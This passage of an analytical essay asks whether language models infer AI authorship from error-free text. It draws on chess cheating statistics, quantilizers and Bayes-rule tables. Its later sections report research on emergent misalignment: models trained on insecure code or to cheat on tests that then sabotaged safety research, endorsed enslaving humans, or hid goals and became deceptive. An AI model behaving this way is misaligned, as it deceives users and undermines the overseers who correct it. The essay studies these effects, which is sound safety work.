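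An earlier system did better in a small test. For *Wronging a Right* (2018), one person read three sets of 100 ungrammatical sentences, half of them real and half generated, and tried to pick out the artificial ones. In the reader's most precise set, they caught 13 of the 50 artificial sentences and mislabelled 3 real ones. In another set, they caught 7 and mislabelled 7, which is no better than guessing. A single artificial error is evidently hard to recognise, though it can be much easier to recognise a collection of them.

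Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, found this difference in code. They had AI models write programs containing logical errors a beginner would make, and compared these with the work of 410 university students. Two annotators judged a mix of 196 programs by Claude Sonnet 4 and 205 by students. They took 83.7% of the AI programs for human work, and rated the AI's mistakes as more plausible than the students', at 4.27 out of 5 compared with 3.78.

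The 83.7% is weaker evidence than it appears, because the paper does not report how often the annotators recognised student programs as human. An annotator who answered "human" every time would have scored 100%. The AI's mix of errors also differed from the students'. Faulty conditions, such as a wrong test in an "if" statement, accounted for 46.4% of the AI's errors and 24.9% of the students'. Of the AI's errors, 7.1% fitted no single named category, compared with 28.3% of the students', whose programs often had several things wrong at once.

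A predictor could use that difference. If each mistake were an independent draw from one of these two distributions, the AI would be roughly 20 times more likely than students to produce ten mistakes in the AI's typical mix. Part of the difference arises because Keramati and colleagues told the models to include exactly one logical error per program.

Real mistakes are also consistent, because many of them come from a misunderstanding. Bauer (2026), in *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, describes a student who doesn't know that a program can skip the second half of an "and" condition when the first half is false. This student will expect an error message wherever the second half would cause one. Explaining the rule may change the student's mind, but an irrelevant comment should not. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), seven models playing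 a mistaken student gave wrong answers with no misunderstanding behind them, and they corrected themselves about equally often whatever feedback they received.

Errors should also change with the writer's age or ability. Real children make fewer grammatical errors as they grow older, but *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible* (2026) found that the grammar of AI-generated children improved sharply by age 5, was best at 10 and slightly worse at 15.

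Training on real human mistakes brings AI writing closer to human writing. The synthetic essays in *Error-Supervised Synthetic Learner Writing for Automated Essay Scoring* (2026) had broadly the same mix of errors as real language learners' essays, but fewer of them. *TRACER* (2026) tested AI models that play customers in customer-service chats. A lack of human imperfection was a reason for judging the customer non-human in 94% to 99% of cases for three general models from the Gemini and Doubao families, but in 3% for a model trained on real customers' conversations.

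A base model also learns from human writing with its mistakes left in, so it may be good at both producing realistic errors and noticing artificial ones. Nobody seems to have tested whether it treats artificial errors as a sign of disguise. If it does, badly faked typos could be worse than none. Suppose artificial-looking typos appear in 30% of texts by disguised AIs, 1% of human texts and 0.1% of texts by open AIs. With the original shares, a text with flawless substance and artificial-looking typos would have a 93% chance of being by a disguised AI.

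### Engine help in chess

Chess officials have long faced a similar problem. Chess programs, called engines, play far better than any human, and a cheat who secretly consults one can mix its moves with ordinary human ones. FIDE, the international chess federation, relies on a statistical method by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan. Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, explain how it works. For each position i, a model estimates the probability rᵢ that an honest player of a given strength would choose the engine's favourite move. The estimate is high when one move is obviously best and lower when several are about equally good. If the player chose the engine's favourite M times, the score is

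z = (M − Σrᵢ) / √(Σrᵢ(1 − rᵢ))

The numerator is the number of matches beyond what the model predicted. The denominator is the standard deviation of that number for an honest player, so z = 2 means two standard deviations more matches than predicted.

The adjustment for difficulty is essential. In 2022 Hans Niemann beat Magnus Carlsen, the world's top player, who later accused him of cheating. Niemann had matched the engine on 71% of the moves Regan tested, about ten percentage points more than players of Carlsen's class usually do. But Regan told The Spectrum, a student newspaper, that the game was easy to play and the model had projected 69%. According to TIME's *A Cheating Scandal Has Rocked the Chess World* (2022), Regan found Niemann's recent play normal for a player of his rating, but did not exonerate him. Error-free text is similarly unremarkable when the subject is easy.

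The FIDE Ethics Commission first treated statistical evidence as decisive in two cases from 2015 and 2016. Under FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024), a score above an official threshold creates a presumption of cheating. The earlier *AC Regulations 2022* required the player to rebut such a presumption.

The base rate matters here too. The European Chess Union's *Arbiters Corner April 2025* (2025) explains that honest players should exceed 70 on Regan's screening index only about once in 30,000 performances, but that officials must still consider how many players they screen. Among 300,000 honest performances, about ten would exceed 70 by chance.

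Help on a few moves hardly changes the score. Suppose the model gives a player a 55% chance of matching the engine on each of 300 moves. The expected number of matches is 165, with a standard deviation of about 8.6. If engine help adds 35 matches, z is 4.1. An honest player would score that high about once in 40,000 times. If it adds 10, z is 1.2, and about one honest player in eight would score at least that high.

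Those few moves can still decide games. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) had weakened engines play each other, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. One well-chosen move from a full-strength engine raised a player's average score from 0.51 to 0.71, and two raised it to 0.82. Similarly, a long report could be ordinary human work except for one step that no human would have found.

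Turk and Polson looked for such help in the order of a player's good and bad moves. Honest players tend to make more mistakes as positions get harder, while a cheat who consults an engine on hard positions may be most accurate just after the position becomes difficult. In simulated games, they rearranged honest players' moves to create this pattern. The totals stayed the same, so Regan's z-score could not distinguish the rearranged games from the originals. A test that used the order of moves ranked about 75% of pairs correctly from a single game each.

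Over a simulated 40-game match, the order-based test caught essentially no cheats who had help on five or fewer of their 40 moves per game. It caught 15% of those with help on eight moves, 79% with twelve and all with twenty. Turk and Polson warned against treating the absence of an alarm as evidence of innocence. The simulated cheats followed the pattern the test was designed to find, so real ones may be harder to catch.

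A predictor could use the same pattern in a text. An expert should make more reasoning errors in difficult steps than in easy ones, so a report with misspelled easy words but no reasoning errors in the difficult steps resembles a chess game played with engine help. But chess officials know a player's rating and can calculate how many mistakes to expect. A predictor has to estimate the writer's ability from the text itself, so it may mistake an exceptional human for an AI.

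Chess players have made that mistake. In 2023 Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's top five players, scored 45.5 points out of 46 in online games, and the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik suggested that this was too improbable to be honest. Chess.com, where Nakamura played, had produced nearly 2,000 reports on his games and found no cheating. Turk and Polson cite an analysis that put the probability of Nakamura's innocence at about 99.6%. A result that is very unlikely for an honest player can still be honest if cheating is rare enough among players of that strength.

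*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) found that the usual ways of weakening a chess engine don't make it play like humans of the same strength. Maia, a model trained on human games, predicted those players' moves much better. Its successor, described in *Maia-2* (2024), improved most on human errors and blunders, but bad moves remained harder to predict than good ones. An AI that learns from enough human mistakes can therefore imitate them better than one that has only been weakened.

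### Typos as a social signal

In 2026 several publications reported that people were making mistakes on purpose to show that no AI had written their text. According to The Atlantic's *The Typo Vibe Shift* (2026), some job applicants add typos to their cover letters, and celebrities and executives have won praise for error-filled messages that seem authentic. *Writers are now deliberately making mistakes* (Pal, 2026) describes writers who add errors because AI detectors can flag polished human prose as AI text. Nicole Ellison, who studies online communication, found in earlier research that people on dating sites took typos as a sign of poor education or carelessness. In *Does a typo prove you're human?* (Hindi, 2026), she suggests that a typo may now show that the writer cared enough to write the message personally.

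These reports are anecdotes and don't show how many people add typos on purpose. Typos would become a stronger sign of a human to a predictor if only human writers added them, but Hollandbeck (2026), in *Contrariwise*, points out that people who use AI can just as easily ask it for misspellings. HeVAR also notes that scammers have long put errors in fraudulent emails to make them seem genuine.

In the original figures, disguised AIs write one in ten AI texts, so 10.8% of AI texts contain typos, compared with 90% of human texts. Human texts are therefore 8.3 times as likely as AI texts to contain typos. If disguised AIs wrote half of all AI texts, 46% of AI texts would contain typos, and the ratio would fall to 2.0.

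Artificial-looking typos are also less suspicious when human writers fake mistakes. In the earlier example, such typos in otherwise flawless work gave a 93% chance of a disguised AI because only 1% of human texts contained them. If 10% did, the probability would fall to 66%.

Other signs of AI writing are changing too. In *为了去AI味，人类开始主动写烂文章了……*, a Chinese column on the fashion for bad writing, 程 (2026) reports that people now avoid dashes because readers associate them with AI. The column also reports that GPT-6 Astra uses long dashes only an eighth as often as people do. A predictor trained mostly on older text could still treat a typo as strong evidence of a human author, and a dash as evidence of an AI, after both had become much less reliable.

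## How much imperfection should a request tolerate, and what does that cost?

A user who wants a human author can allow more errors, so that many human texts would meet the request. How many to allow depends mainly on the predictor's prior probability that an author is an AI. If that probability is very low, the user can ask for work that only the best human writers produce. At 10%, the risk of an AI author will stay above 5% however many errors the user allows.

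### A rule for setting the standard

Let p be the base rate of AI authorship, h the share of human texts that meet a standard, and a the share of AI texts that meet it. By Bayes' rule, a text that meets the standard has an AI author with probability

pa / (pa + (1 − p)h)

To keep this probability at or below a limit e, the standard has to satisfy

h ≥ [p / (1 − p)] × a × (1 − e) / e

Suppose 90% of AI texts meet the standard and the user accepts a 5% chance that the author is an AI. The last two terms then come to 0.9 × 19 = 17.1. If 0.1% of authors are AIs, at least 1.7% of human texts must meet the standard. This minimum rises to 17% with 1% AI authors and 90% with 5%. With 10%, the formula gives 190%, so no standard qualifies.

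Tolerating errors raises h, but never above 100%. The next table shows this for 500-word texts, using the earlier model of careful and careless reviewers and an AI that makes 0.1 errors per 1,000 words.

| Errors tolerated | Human texts that qualify | Probability of an AI author, from a 1% base rate | From a 10% base rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31% | 3% | 25% |
| Up to two | 49% | 2% | 19% |
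| Up to five | 84% | 1% | 12% |

If 1% of authors are AIs, a request can demand perfect spelling and the probability of an AI author still stays within the 5% limit. If 10% are AIs, tolerating any number of typos can lower that probability only to 10%, which is still over the limit.

Tolerance matters more for errors of substance, because so few long texts are free of them. If 1% of authors were AIs, a user could safely ask for a research paper without potentially substantive mistakes, since the GPT-5 checker flagged none in 73% of published papers on AI. Asking for a paper with no flags at all would not be safe, because only 0.8% of those papers had none.

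The base rate is uncertain. For .gov pages, the 0.8% AI share from Bestvater and colleagues would allow a standard that 14% of human pages meet, while the 5.8% from Visokay and colleagues would rule out every standard. The predictor's estimate may differ from both. Hubinger and colleagues suggested measuring the probability a model assigns to an event before conditioning on it. They expected this to be harder for imagined versions of the present than for predictions of the future.

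The rule also treats every AI author as dangerous. If one AI author in 100 is malign, and malign AIs meet the standard no more often than other AIs, the chance of a malign author can't exceed 1%, however strict the request. This limit doesn't hold for work that a malign AI is especially likely to produce or fake, such as a sudden full solution to alignment. As a further safeguard, Hubinger and colleagues suggested describing a world where developers build AI by a relatively safe method, so that any AI author the model predicts is more likely to be harmless.

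### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a similar limit for AI agents. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions, such as the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks them by expected usefulness and picks one at random from the top fraction q. An agent that always took the top-ranked action might reduce cancer rates by spreading some other fatal illness. A quantilizer would be much less likely to do so, because hardly any human would.

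A quantilizer that picks from the top fraction q of actions can make an action at most 1/q times as likely as before. If it uses the top 10%, its expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of the original distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. A random apple is very likely fine, but optimising as hard as possible might mean choosing only among bad ones.

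The same bound applies to text. If AI wrote a share p of all texts, it wrote at most p/q of the top fraction q. If p is 1%, q must be at least 20% to guarantee that AI wrote no more than 5% of the top fraction. The tolerance rule gives a slightly lower figure, 18%, because it assumes that one AI text in ten misses the standard.

According to *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an essay that applies the idea to text predictors, as q shrinks the model may first write as an extremely capable biologist who could be alive today, then as one too capable to be likely to exist, and eventually as a deceptive AI pretending to be a biologist. Finding a one-in-1,000 text also takes about 1,000 samples, and the essay concludes that the computing power would probably be better used to train a bigger model for longer. A commenter replied that quantilizers were never meant to make text predictors safer,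 only to be safer than agents that don't start from human behaviour.

A prompt already selects among possible documents. RyanCarey (2021) points out in *RyanCarey's Shortform* that a language model resembles a quantilizer whose q is the tiny probability that a human would write the prompt. A quantilizer can make any outcome at most 1/q times more likely. If one document in a million starts like the prompt, AI authors could become up to a million times more common, so the bound gives no useful guarantee. The actual increase may be small, because a prompt can be improbable for reasons unrelated to AI, such as naming an obscure village.

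The guarantee also assumes that the starting distribution is safe, and a predictor only approximates the humans it learned from. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that pursue a reward while staying close to a predictor of trusted humans. In an unfamiliar situation, a good predictor gives some probability to things those humans would never do, because it can't rule them out. The paper proves that an agent can exploit this to earn nearly the maximum reward while staying close to the predictor, even if the humans would never have behaved that way. A quantilizer has a similar weakness. If the predictor gives a 1 in 10,000 chance to something no human would do, picking from the top 1% could raise that to 1 in 100.

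According to *When to use quantilization*, quantilizing improves on plain imitation only when some fairly common actions do much better than average. Unlike a scientific breakthrough, clean spelling fits this description, since about a third of short peer reviews have it.

### When to stop asking for more

Asking for more than a model can do makes the model more likely to predict an AI author, without improving the answer. Hubinger and colleagues therefore advised staying on what they called the capability elicitation frontier, where a request matches the best the model can do. To find it, a user would rank requests from most to least probable, measure the quality of the answers to each, and stop once quality no longer improves.

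The scores and human shares in the following example are invented. The probabilities assume 1% AI authors, 90% of whose texts meet each standard.

| Request | Human texts that meet it | Probability of an AI author | Measured score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competent work | 50% | 1.8% | 60 |
| Good professional work | 20% | 4.3% | 72 |
| Work by a leading expert | 2% | 31% | 78 |
| The best work ever written | 0.1% | 90% | 78 |

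The last request nearly triples the probability of an AI author, with no gain. Stopping at the third still leaves a 31% chance of an AI author, so a user who accepts at most a 5% chance has to stop at the second and give up six points.

A better score can also be a warning sign, because the model may have begun to predict an AI author. The user has to try at least one request past the frontier to find it. Hubinger and colleagues mostly assumed that merely looking at a model's prediction of a malign superintelligence would be fatal, which would make even a trial request dangerous.

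Developers may be unwilling to give up much performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, considers a related proposal to limit how strongly AI agents optimise. It argues that this would probably not be worthwhile, because it would make agents worse at planning and carrying out tasks in general.

### Risk over many requests

If each of 20 independent requests has a 5% chance of an AI author, the chance of at least one is 64%. To keep the total risk at 5%, the chance per request can be only about 0.26%. If 0.1% of authors are AIs, at least 35% of human texts would then have to meet the standard, compared with 1.7% when the 5% limit applies to a single request. If 1% are AIs, no standard would keep the risk that low.

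A majority vote over the answers to similar requests could reduce this risk, but Hubinger and colleagues noted that it works only if a single malign answer wouldn't be catastrophic. For example, the model might predict that a malign AI would try to hack the computers it runs on.

Feeding one answer into the next request is riskier than making separate requests. Suppose 20% of human texts and 90% of AI texts meet the standard in each round, independently, and the base rate of AI authors is 1%. After one round, the probability of an AI author is 4.3%. If each round builds on the last, it rises to 17% after two rounds and 48% after three, because only 0.8% of human texts would meet the standard all three times. With three separate requests, the chance of an AI author in at least one would be about 12%. The difference would be smaller if people who do well in one round usually do well in the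 next.

Hubinger and colleagues thought this build-up had a limit, because the model should eventually conclude, correctly, that a predictor like itself wrote the earlier research. They still considered that dangerous, because the model might not expect such a predictor to be aligned. They also warned that training a model on the combined results would add AI text to its training data and so lead it to expect AI authors.

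### Shorter requests and later corrections

People get short texts right much more often than long ones, so a user can reduce the risk by dividing the work. By the earlier estimate, the average AI research paper has about 6.5 mistakes and only 0.16% of papers have none. If mistakes fall at random, a tenth of a paper averages 0.65 mistakes and has none 52% of the time. With 1% AI authors, 90% of whose texts are flawless at either length, the probability of an AI author is 85% for a flawless whole paper and 1.7% for a flawless section. Ten separate sections carry a total risk of about 16%, which is much lower than 85% but still above the 5% limit. This reduction also depends on leaving the finished sections out of later prompts, so someone else has to make them fit together.

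Another option is to accept an ordinary flawed draft and correct it afterwards. Correcting a draft can't change which author the model was predicting when it generated the text. If the model was predicting an AI author in 1% of drafts and people correct every draft, the share stays at 1%. If they discard the drafts with errors instead, the share rises, because drafts with a predicted AI author are less likely to contain errors.

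The best method of correction depends on the work. Tests can show that a program gives wrong results, and a proof assistant can locate the step that fails. For other work, people have to find the mistakes, perhaps with AI help. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), people working with CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that criticises code, wrote better-rated critiques than people alone in 60% of comparisons. CriticGPT alone beat people in 63%, so by this measure adding people to the model didn't improve the critiques. Using an AI critic brings an AI back into the process, but people can check each criticism before acting on it.

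Corrections are better at removing honest mistakes than hidden sabotage. Hubinger and colleagues considered accepting output even from a predicted malign AI, as long as it was a machine-checkable proof. They thought this was unlikely to work, because nobody knows how to formally verify most of what people want from a powerful AI. They also expected any checking system to have weaknesses, especially if people saw the output. A modest request followed by corrections avoids much of this problem, because it makes a malign author less likely.

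### Flawed prompts and worse answers

Accepting mistakes in an answer means spending time to repair them. Putting mistakes in the prompt, perhaps to suggest a human author, can also make the answer worse.

An early study, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found that Codex wrote worse code after examples with subtle bugs than after clean ones. The gap grew with model size, and an instruction to write correct code helped only a little. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) notes that larger models still wrote more correct code after buggy examples than smaller models did.

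*Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) reports that when the code to be completed contained a potential bug, the share of programs that passed their tests fell from between 41% and 55% to between 0.5% and 3%. Many completions barely changed, as if the bug had gone undetected, and others changed but failed to work around it, so the drop does not mean that the models were imitating a careless programmer.

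Models can also repeat bugs without seeing any in the prompt. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, gave seven models the code leading up to 546 known bugs in Java projects and had them write the next line. On average, the models produced about as many buggy lines as correct ones. Of the 184 buggy lines by GPT-4o, 152 were identical to the historical bug, which suggests that it had memorised them. Three ways of choosing the best of several completions, including a majority vote, didn't reduce errors much, so a user would need a check that doesn't depend on the model's own drafts.

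Typos in a question can reduce accuracy too. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put a typo in 10% of the words in test questions. When the typos came from hitting the wrong key, as in "expkains", GPT-5.4's average accuracy fell from 91% to 82%, and from 91% to 76% when the model reasoned at length before answering. Adding fillers such as "um" made almost no difference to the accuracy of the four smaller models in the main tests. A prompt can therefore sound informal and human without the loss of accuracy that misspellings cause.

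Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to the way models split words into tokens. A typo breaks a familiar word into unusual pieces, which draw attention away from the rest of the question. On this account, the model misreads the question, so its wrong answer isn't evidence of which author it inferred. Correcting the spelling before the model answered did not reliably restore accuracy.

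The size of the effect for ordinary writing is uncertain. A typo in every tenth word is about 18 times the error rate in ICLR reviews. Even at the same typo rate, wrong keys lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on mathematics questions by 18 percentage points in the main test but 5 in a smaller controlled one. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) found that typos affected some models much more than others, perhaps enough to change their ranking. Larger models handled typos better in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), but *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) found that they were not always more robust.

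A user who tolerates errors can encounter the same problem when a model continues its own flawed draft. In the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, models made more mistakes when the prompt contained earlier ones. Telling them to check their own work did not fully solve this, but removing the earlier answers from the prompt helped. Removing them may also be better than correcting them and leaving them in, because a long, corrected draft gives the predictor more error-free text to attribute to an AI.

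### Accepting mistakes and asking for them

Requesting mistakes can appear to solve the base-rate problem. Suppose AI wrote 10% of 500-word texts, and one AI author in ten disguises itself by making errors as often as people do. If a request allows up to two errors, the probability of an AI author is 18%. If it requires one or two errors, and the predictor takes the requirement at face value, the probability falls to 3.7%, within the 5% limit.

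But the probability of a disguised AI author is about 1% in both cases, the same as its base rate, and the user now has mistakes to correct. When the requested substance is exceptional, typos can make a disguised AI more likely, as in the earlier example with three kinds of author. A user who needs a lower risk would do better to keep the prompt clean, ask for less demanding substance and correct any mistakes.

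## Does the concern apply to today's AI assistants?

An assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude already speaks as an AI, so an error-free answer gives the model no new reason to predict an AI author. The kind of AI the answer portrays matters more, and mistakes can suggest a worse kind than flawlessness does. In several experiments, training a model on insecure code or wrong advice made it behave badly on unrelated questions.

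### The assistant as a character

The persona selection model, a theory that Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set out in February 2026, treats a chatbot as a character in a text that a language model is writing. During pre-training, the language model learns to predict many characters, including real people, fictional people and robots. Post-training then refines one of them, called the Assistant. According to the theory, a chatbot's behaviour depends largely on the traits the language model gives this character.

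Training examples are evidence about those traits. The theory predicts that training on an answer makes the Assistant more like whoever would have given that answer. For example, a model trained to use archaic names for birds later gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the 1880s. This is still author inference, but the author is known to be an AI and only its character is uncertain.

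Some evidence comes from odd behaviour that no developer would have trained for. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer. Marks and colleagues think it was drawing on human characters. In another test, they started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a remark about not revealing its secret goal, and the model named paperclips as the goal, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. The test shows that an assistant can draw on fictional AIs with bad aims, but it doesn't show that Claude had a secret goal, because the researchers had supplied that idea.

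Marks and colleagues also cite a study of models' internal activations, which found a direction with the Assistant at one extreme, near helpful human professionals. Pushing the activations the other way made models respond as though they were not AIs. The same direction exists in base models, so post-training did not create it. Another study found that under 1% of the features in a post-trained model were new, though Marks and colleagues caution that current tools may be better at finding old features than new ones.

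### Is there anything behind the character?

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant character explains everything a chatbot does. At one extreme, the language model runs characters the way an operating system runs programs, and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is an alien agent that only plays the Assistant and could one day stop doing so.

Between these extremes, post-training might create a simple mechanism for switching characters. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. If developers train the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to play Bob whenever the subject comes up. The chatbot would then mislead users even though neither character lies.

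One experiment tested whether the Assistant's preferences affect text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user planned to ask for a probability calculation if a coin landed heads and for help poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. The model completed the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many such messages, its base model gave each result a probability of about 50%, so post-training changed what the model predicted a user would write. An alien agent with preferences could explain this, but so could the Assistant's traits affecting how the model writes other characters.

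Some critics think reinforcement learning is making it outdated to view the Assistant as an imitated character. Developers increasingly reward models for completing long tasks, which can produce goal-directed behaviour without a character to imitate. Neural networks, for example, have learned to play Go at a superhuman level without seeing any human games. One prediction is that the Assistant will survive, but that training will gradually change it until it no longer resembles any character in the original training text. Marks and colleagues agree that more post-training could weaken their theory, but their impression was that it had remained just as useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

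If the critics are right, the original concern matters less, because a model with goals of its own could be dangerous whether or not a request exceeds what humans can do. Asking it for less perfect work would not make it safer.

### Insecure code, wrong advice and cheating

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on 6,000 coding tasks. Every training answer was code with a security hole and no explanation. Afterwards, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, sometimes asserting that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. On eight selected questions, 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none before fine-tuning. For GPT-4.1, the figure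 was about 50%. Models trained on secure code showed no similar change.

GPT-4o also became broadly misaligned when Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained it on incorrect answers in any of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). Inside the model, they found a feature that was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. This supports the persona selection model, because the training seems to have strengthened a type of character that GPT-4o could already portray.

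Training a model to cheat can also lead to other bad behaviour. Marks and colleagues report that a Claude model trained to cheat on coding tasks also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. Wang and colleagues found a milder effect when they trained models to cheat on real coding tasks. These models gave no misaligned answers to the main questions, but they became more deceptive in other tests.

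Emergent misalignment does not depend on post-training. Betley and colleagues also found it in a base model, at a higher rate than in the post-trained version. The difference in rates is uncertain, because they had to put their questions inside a program to get usable answers, and some answers could count as either insecure code or misalignment.

### How well the results replicate

The effect varies widely between models. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models they trained on insecure code became misaligned in both runs, and those two were among the largest. Schreiber and Goldstein also point out that Betley and colleagues had chosen their eight questions because the answers were interesting. The rate of misaligned answers was 20% on those eight questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

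Stopping training early often prevented the problem. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein found an earlier version of the model that had learned at least 90% of the coding task and showed no significant misalignment. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would work, based on experiments with a smaller model.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result). Average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B to 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B, with no clear relation to model size. The two newest models, Qwen3.8 27B and Gemma 4 31B, changed least. The Qwen model may have changed so little because the training method adjusted only part of its unusual architecture. Gemma averaged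 0.079 but scored 0.425 for deception, so a low average can hide a large change in one behaviour.

Minor features of the training data matter too. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, but that most of this effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for answer length. Emergent misalignment is therefore a real risk of some kinds of training, but wrong answers in the data do not always cause it.

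### Careless mistakes and knowing falsehoods

The author of a wrong answer may be careless, ignorant or dishonest. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested how much this distinction matters, using wrong answers with no harmful content. They sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness and fine-tuned Qwen3.6 27B separately on each level. In one mathematics problem, the correct answer was 108. A mildly wrong solution set up the calculation correctly but gave 110, while one of the most wrong changed several numbers in the problem and arrived at 240. After training on the mildest mathematical errors, 4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with more than 60% after training on the worst.

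The worst answers might have had this effect because they were absurd, not because the model represented them as false. A second experiment helps to separate these explanations. The researchers taught the model 12 false claims about recent events, each in two ways. One set of training answers only asserted the claim, and the other described a coherent world in which it was true. The bare assertions caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 claims. Misalignment was generally higher when the model's activations still favoured the true version after training. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues concluded that the harm comes from training a model to state what it still represents as false, which is close to training it to lie. They tested only Qwen and Gemma models.

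The results for bad advice seem to differ, since Wang and colleagues found slightly more misalignment after subtly wrong advice than after obviously wrong advice. But the subtle answers were harmful and convincing, as a deceiver's would be, while the obvious ones were often cartoonish. Models trained on the cartoonish advice also gave more absurd answers, which the researchers counted as incoherent instead of misaligned.

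Ordinary human errors seem much less dangerous. Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on incorrect math solutions written by people and on insecure code from real projects. Some of the resulting models gave misaligned answers, but these models had also become incoherent, and training on good human data had a similar effect. Models that remained coherent gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time. The feature linked to morally questionable characters was barely active. The researchers did not rule out that more clearly malicious human data could have a stronger effect.

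Incompetence alone doesn't explain the bad behaviour. According to *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), training on incorrect advice lowered models' scores on a test of general knowledge, but training them to act as a malicious character left the scores almost unchanged.

Bayes' rule shows why the type of mistake matters. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an assistant is portraying a malicious character. This figure and the others in this table are invented.

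| What the answer contains | Chance from a good character | Chance from a malicious one | Probability of a malicious character |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A typo | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| A harmful error nobody asked for | 1% | 20% | 17% |
| The same error, openly requested | 95% | 95% | 1% |
| No harmful error | 99% | 80% | 0.8% |

A typo is not evidence of an assistant's character if good and malicious assistants make typos equally often. An answer without harmful errors is slightly reassuring, as long as the reader could have detected such errors.

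Some critics say the persona selection model could have explained the opposite result just as easily. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so if training on it had left models harmless, the theory's supporters could have said that the Assistant had only become careless. Suppose one programmer in 1,000 is a saboteur who always leaves a security hole, and the rest leave one in 30% of tasks. One hole raises the probability that a programmer is a saboteur only from 0.1% to 0.3%. Ten holes in ten tasks raise it to 99%, if careless mistakes are independent. But if 5% of the honest programmers don't know about the problem and leave the hole every time, the probability never rises above about 2%, however many holes there are.

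Defenders reply that many of the training examples don't look like honest mistakes. Some make a file open to everyone for no apparent reason. They also say the theory predicts only an increase in malicious behaviour, not that most answers will be malicious. Both replies are reasonable, but the theory would be more convincing if it predicted new results rather than explaining old ones.

### When someone asked for the flaw

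Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code after changing the prompts so that the user explicitly asked for it, for example, to teach a class. These models did not become misaligned in the same way. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and one who learns to act the part of a bully in a school play.

Developers now use this idea, called inoculation prompting, to train assistants. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic used it for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The paper cites evidence that the technique gives only partial protection when models learn to cheat through reinforcement learning.

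Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, got better results. They gave Llama 3.3 70B coding problems with faulty tests and rewarded it for passing them, so it learned to cheat, for instance by ending the program before the tests ran. The model became more misaligned, but when the training prompt said that cheating was acceptable, it ended up about as well behaved as models that had never cheated. Jose and Stastny note that another replication found no measurable benefit.

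They then tried to give the model the same reassurance in advance, by training it on about 56,000 documents that described cheating as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. When asked about cheating, the model said it approved, even under challenge. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Training on a flaw can therefore still do harm, even after the model has been taught to say the flaw is acceptable.

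An open request can also hide the problem instead of removing it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, retested GPT-4.1 after training it on insecure code that users had requested for education. It gave misaligned answers when the test questions resembled the training prompts. After training with inoculation prompts, even a similar instruction with the opposite meaning could trigger bad behaviour. Bad behaviour was less common when the model had written its own training answers or when the answers included reasoning, but it still occurred.

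### Accepting a flaw in one answer

All these experiments changed the model by training it on many flawed answers, but the model doesn't change when a user accepts one flawed answer. And if the user asked for a rough draft or a few typos, a helpful assistant would supply them.

Flaws left in a conversation can still affect later answers. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which examples of bad medical or security advice in the prompt, without any training, led to misaligned answers 2% to 17% of the time. Examples of insecure code had no such effect. Removing seriously wrong advice from a conversation is therefore a sensible precaution, but a misspelled word is unlikely to matter.

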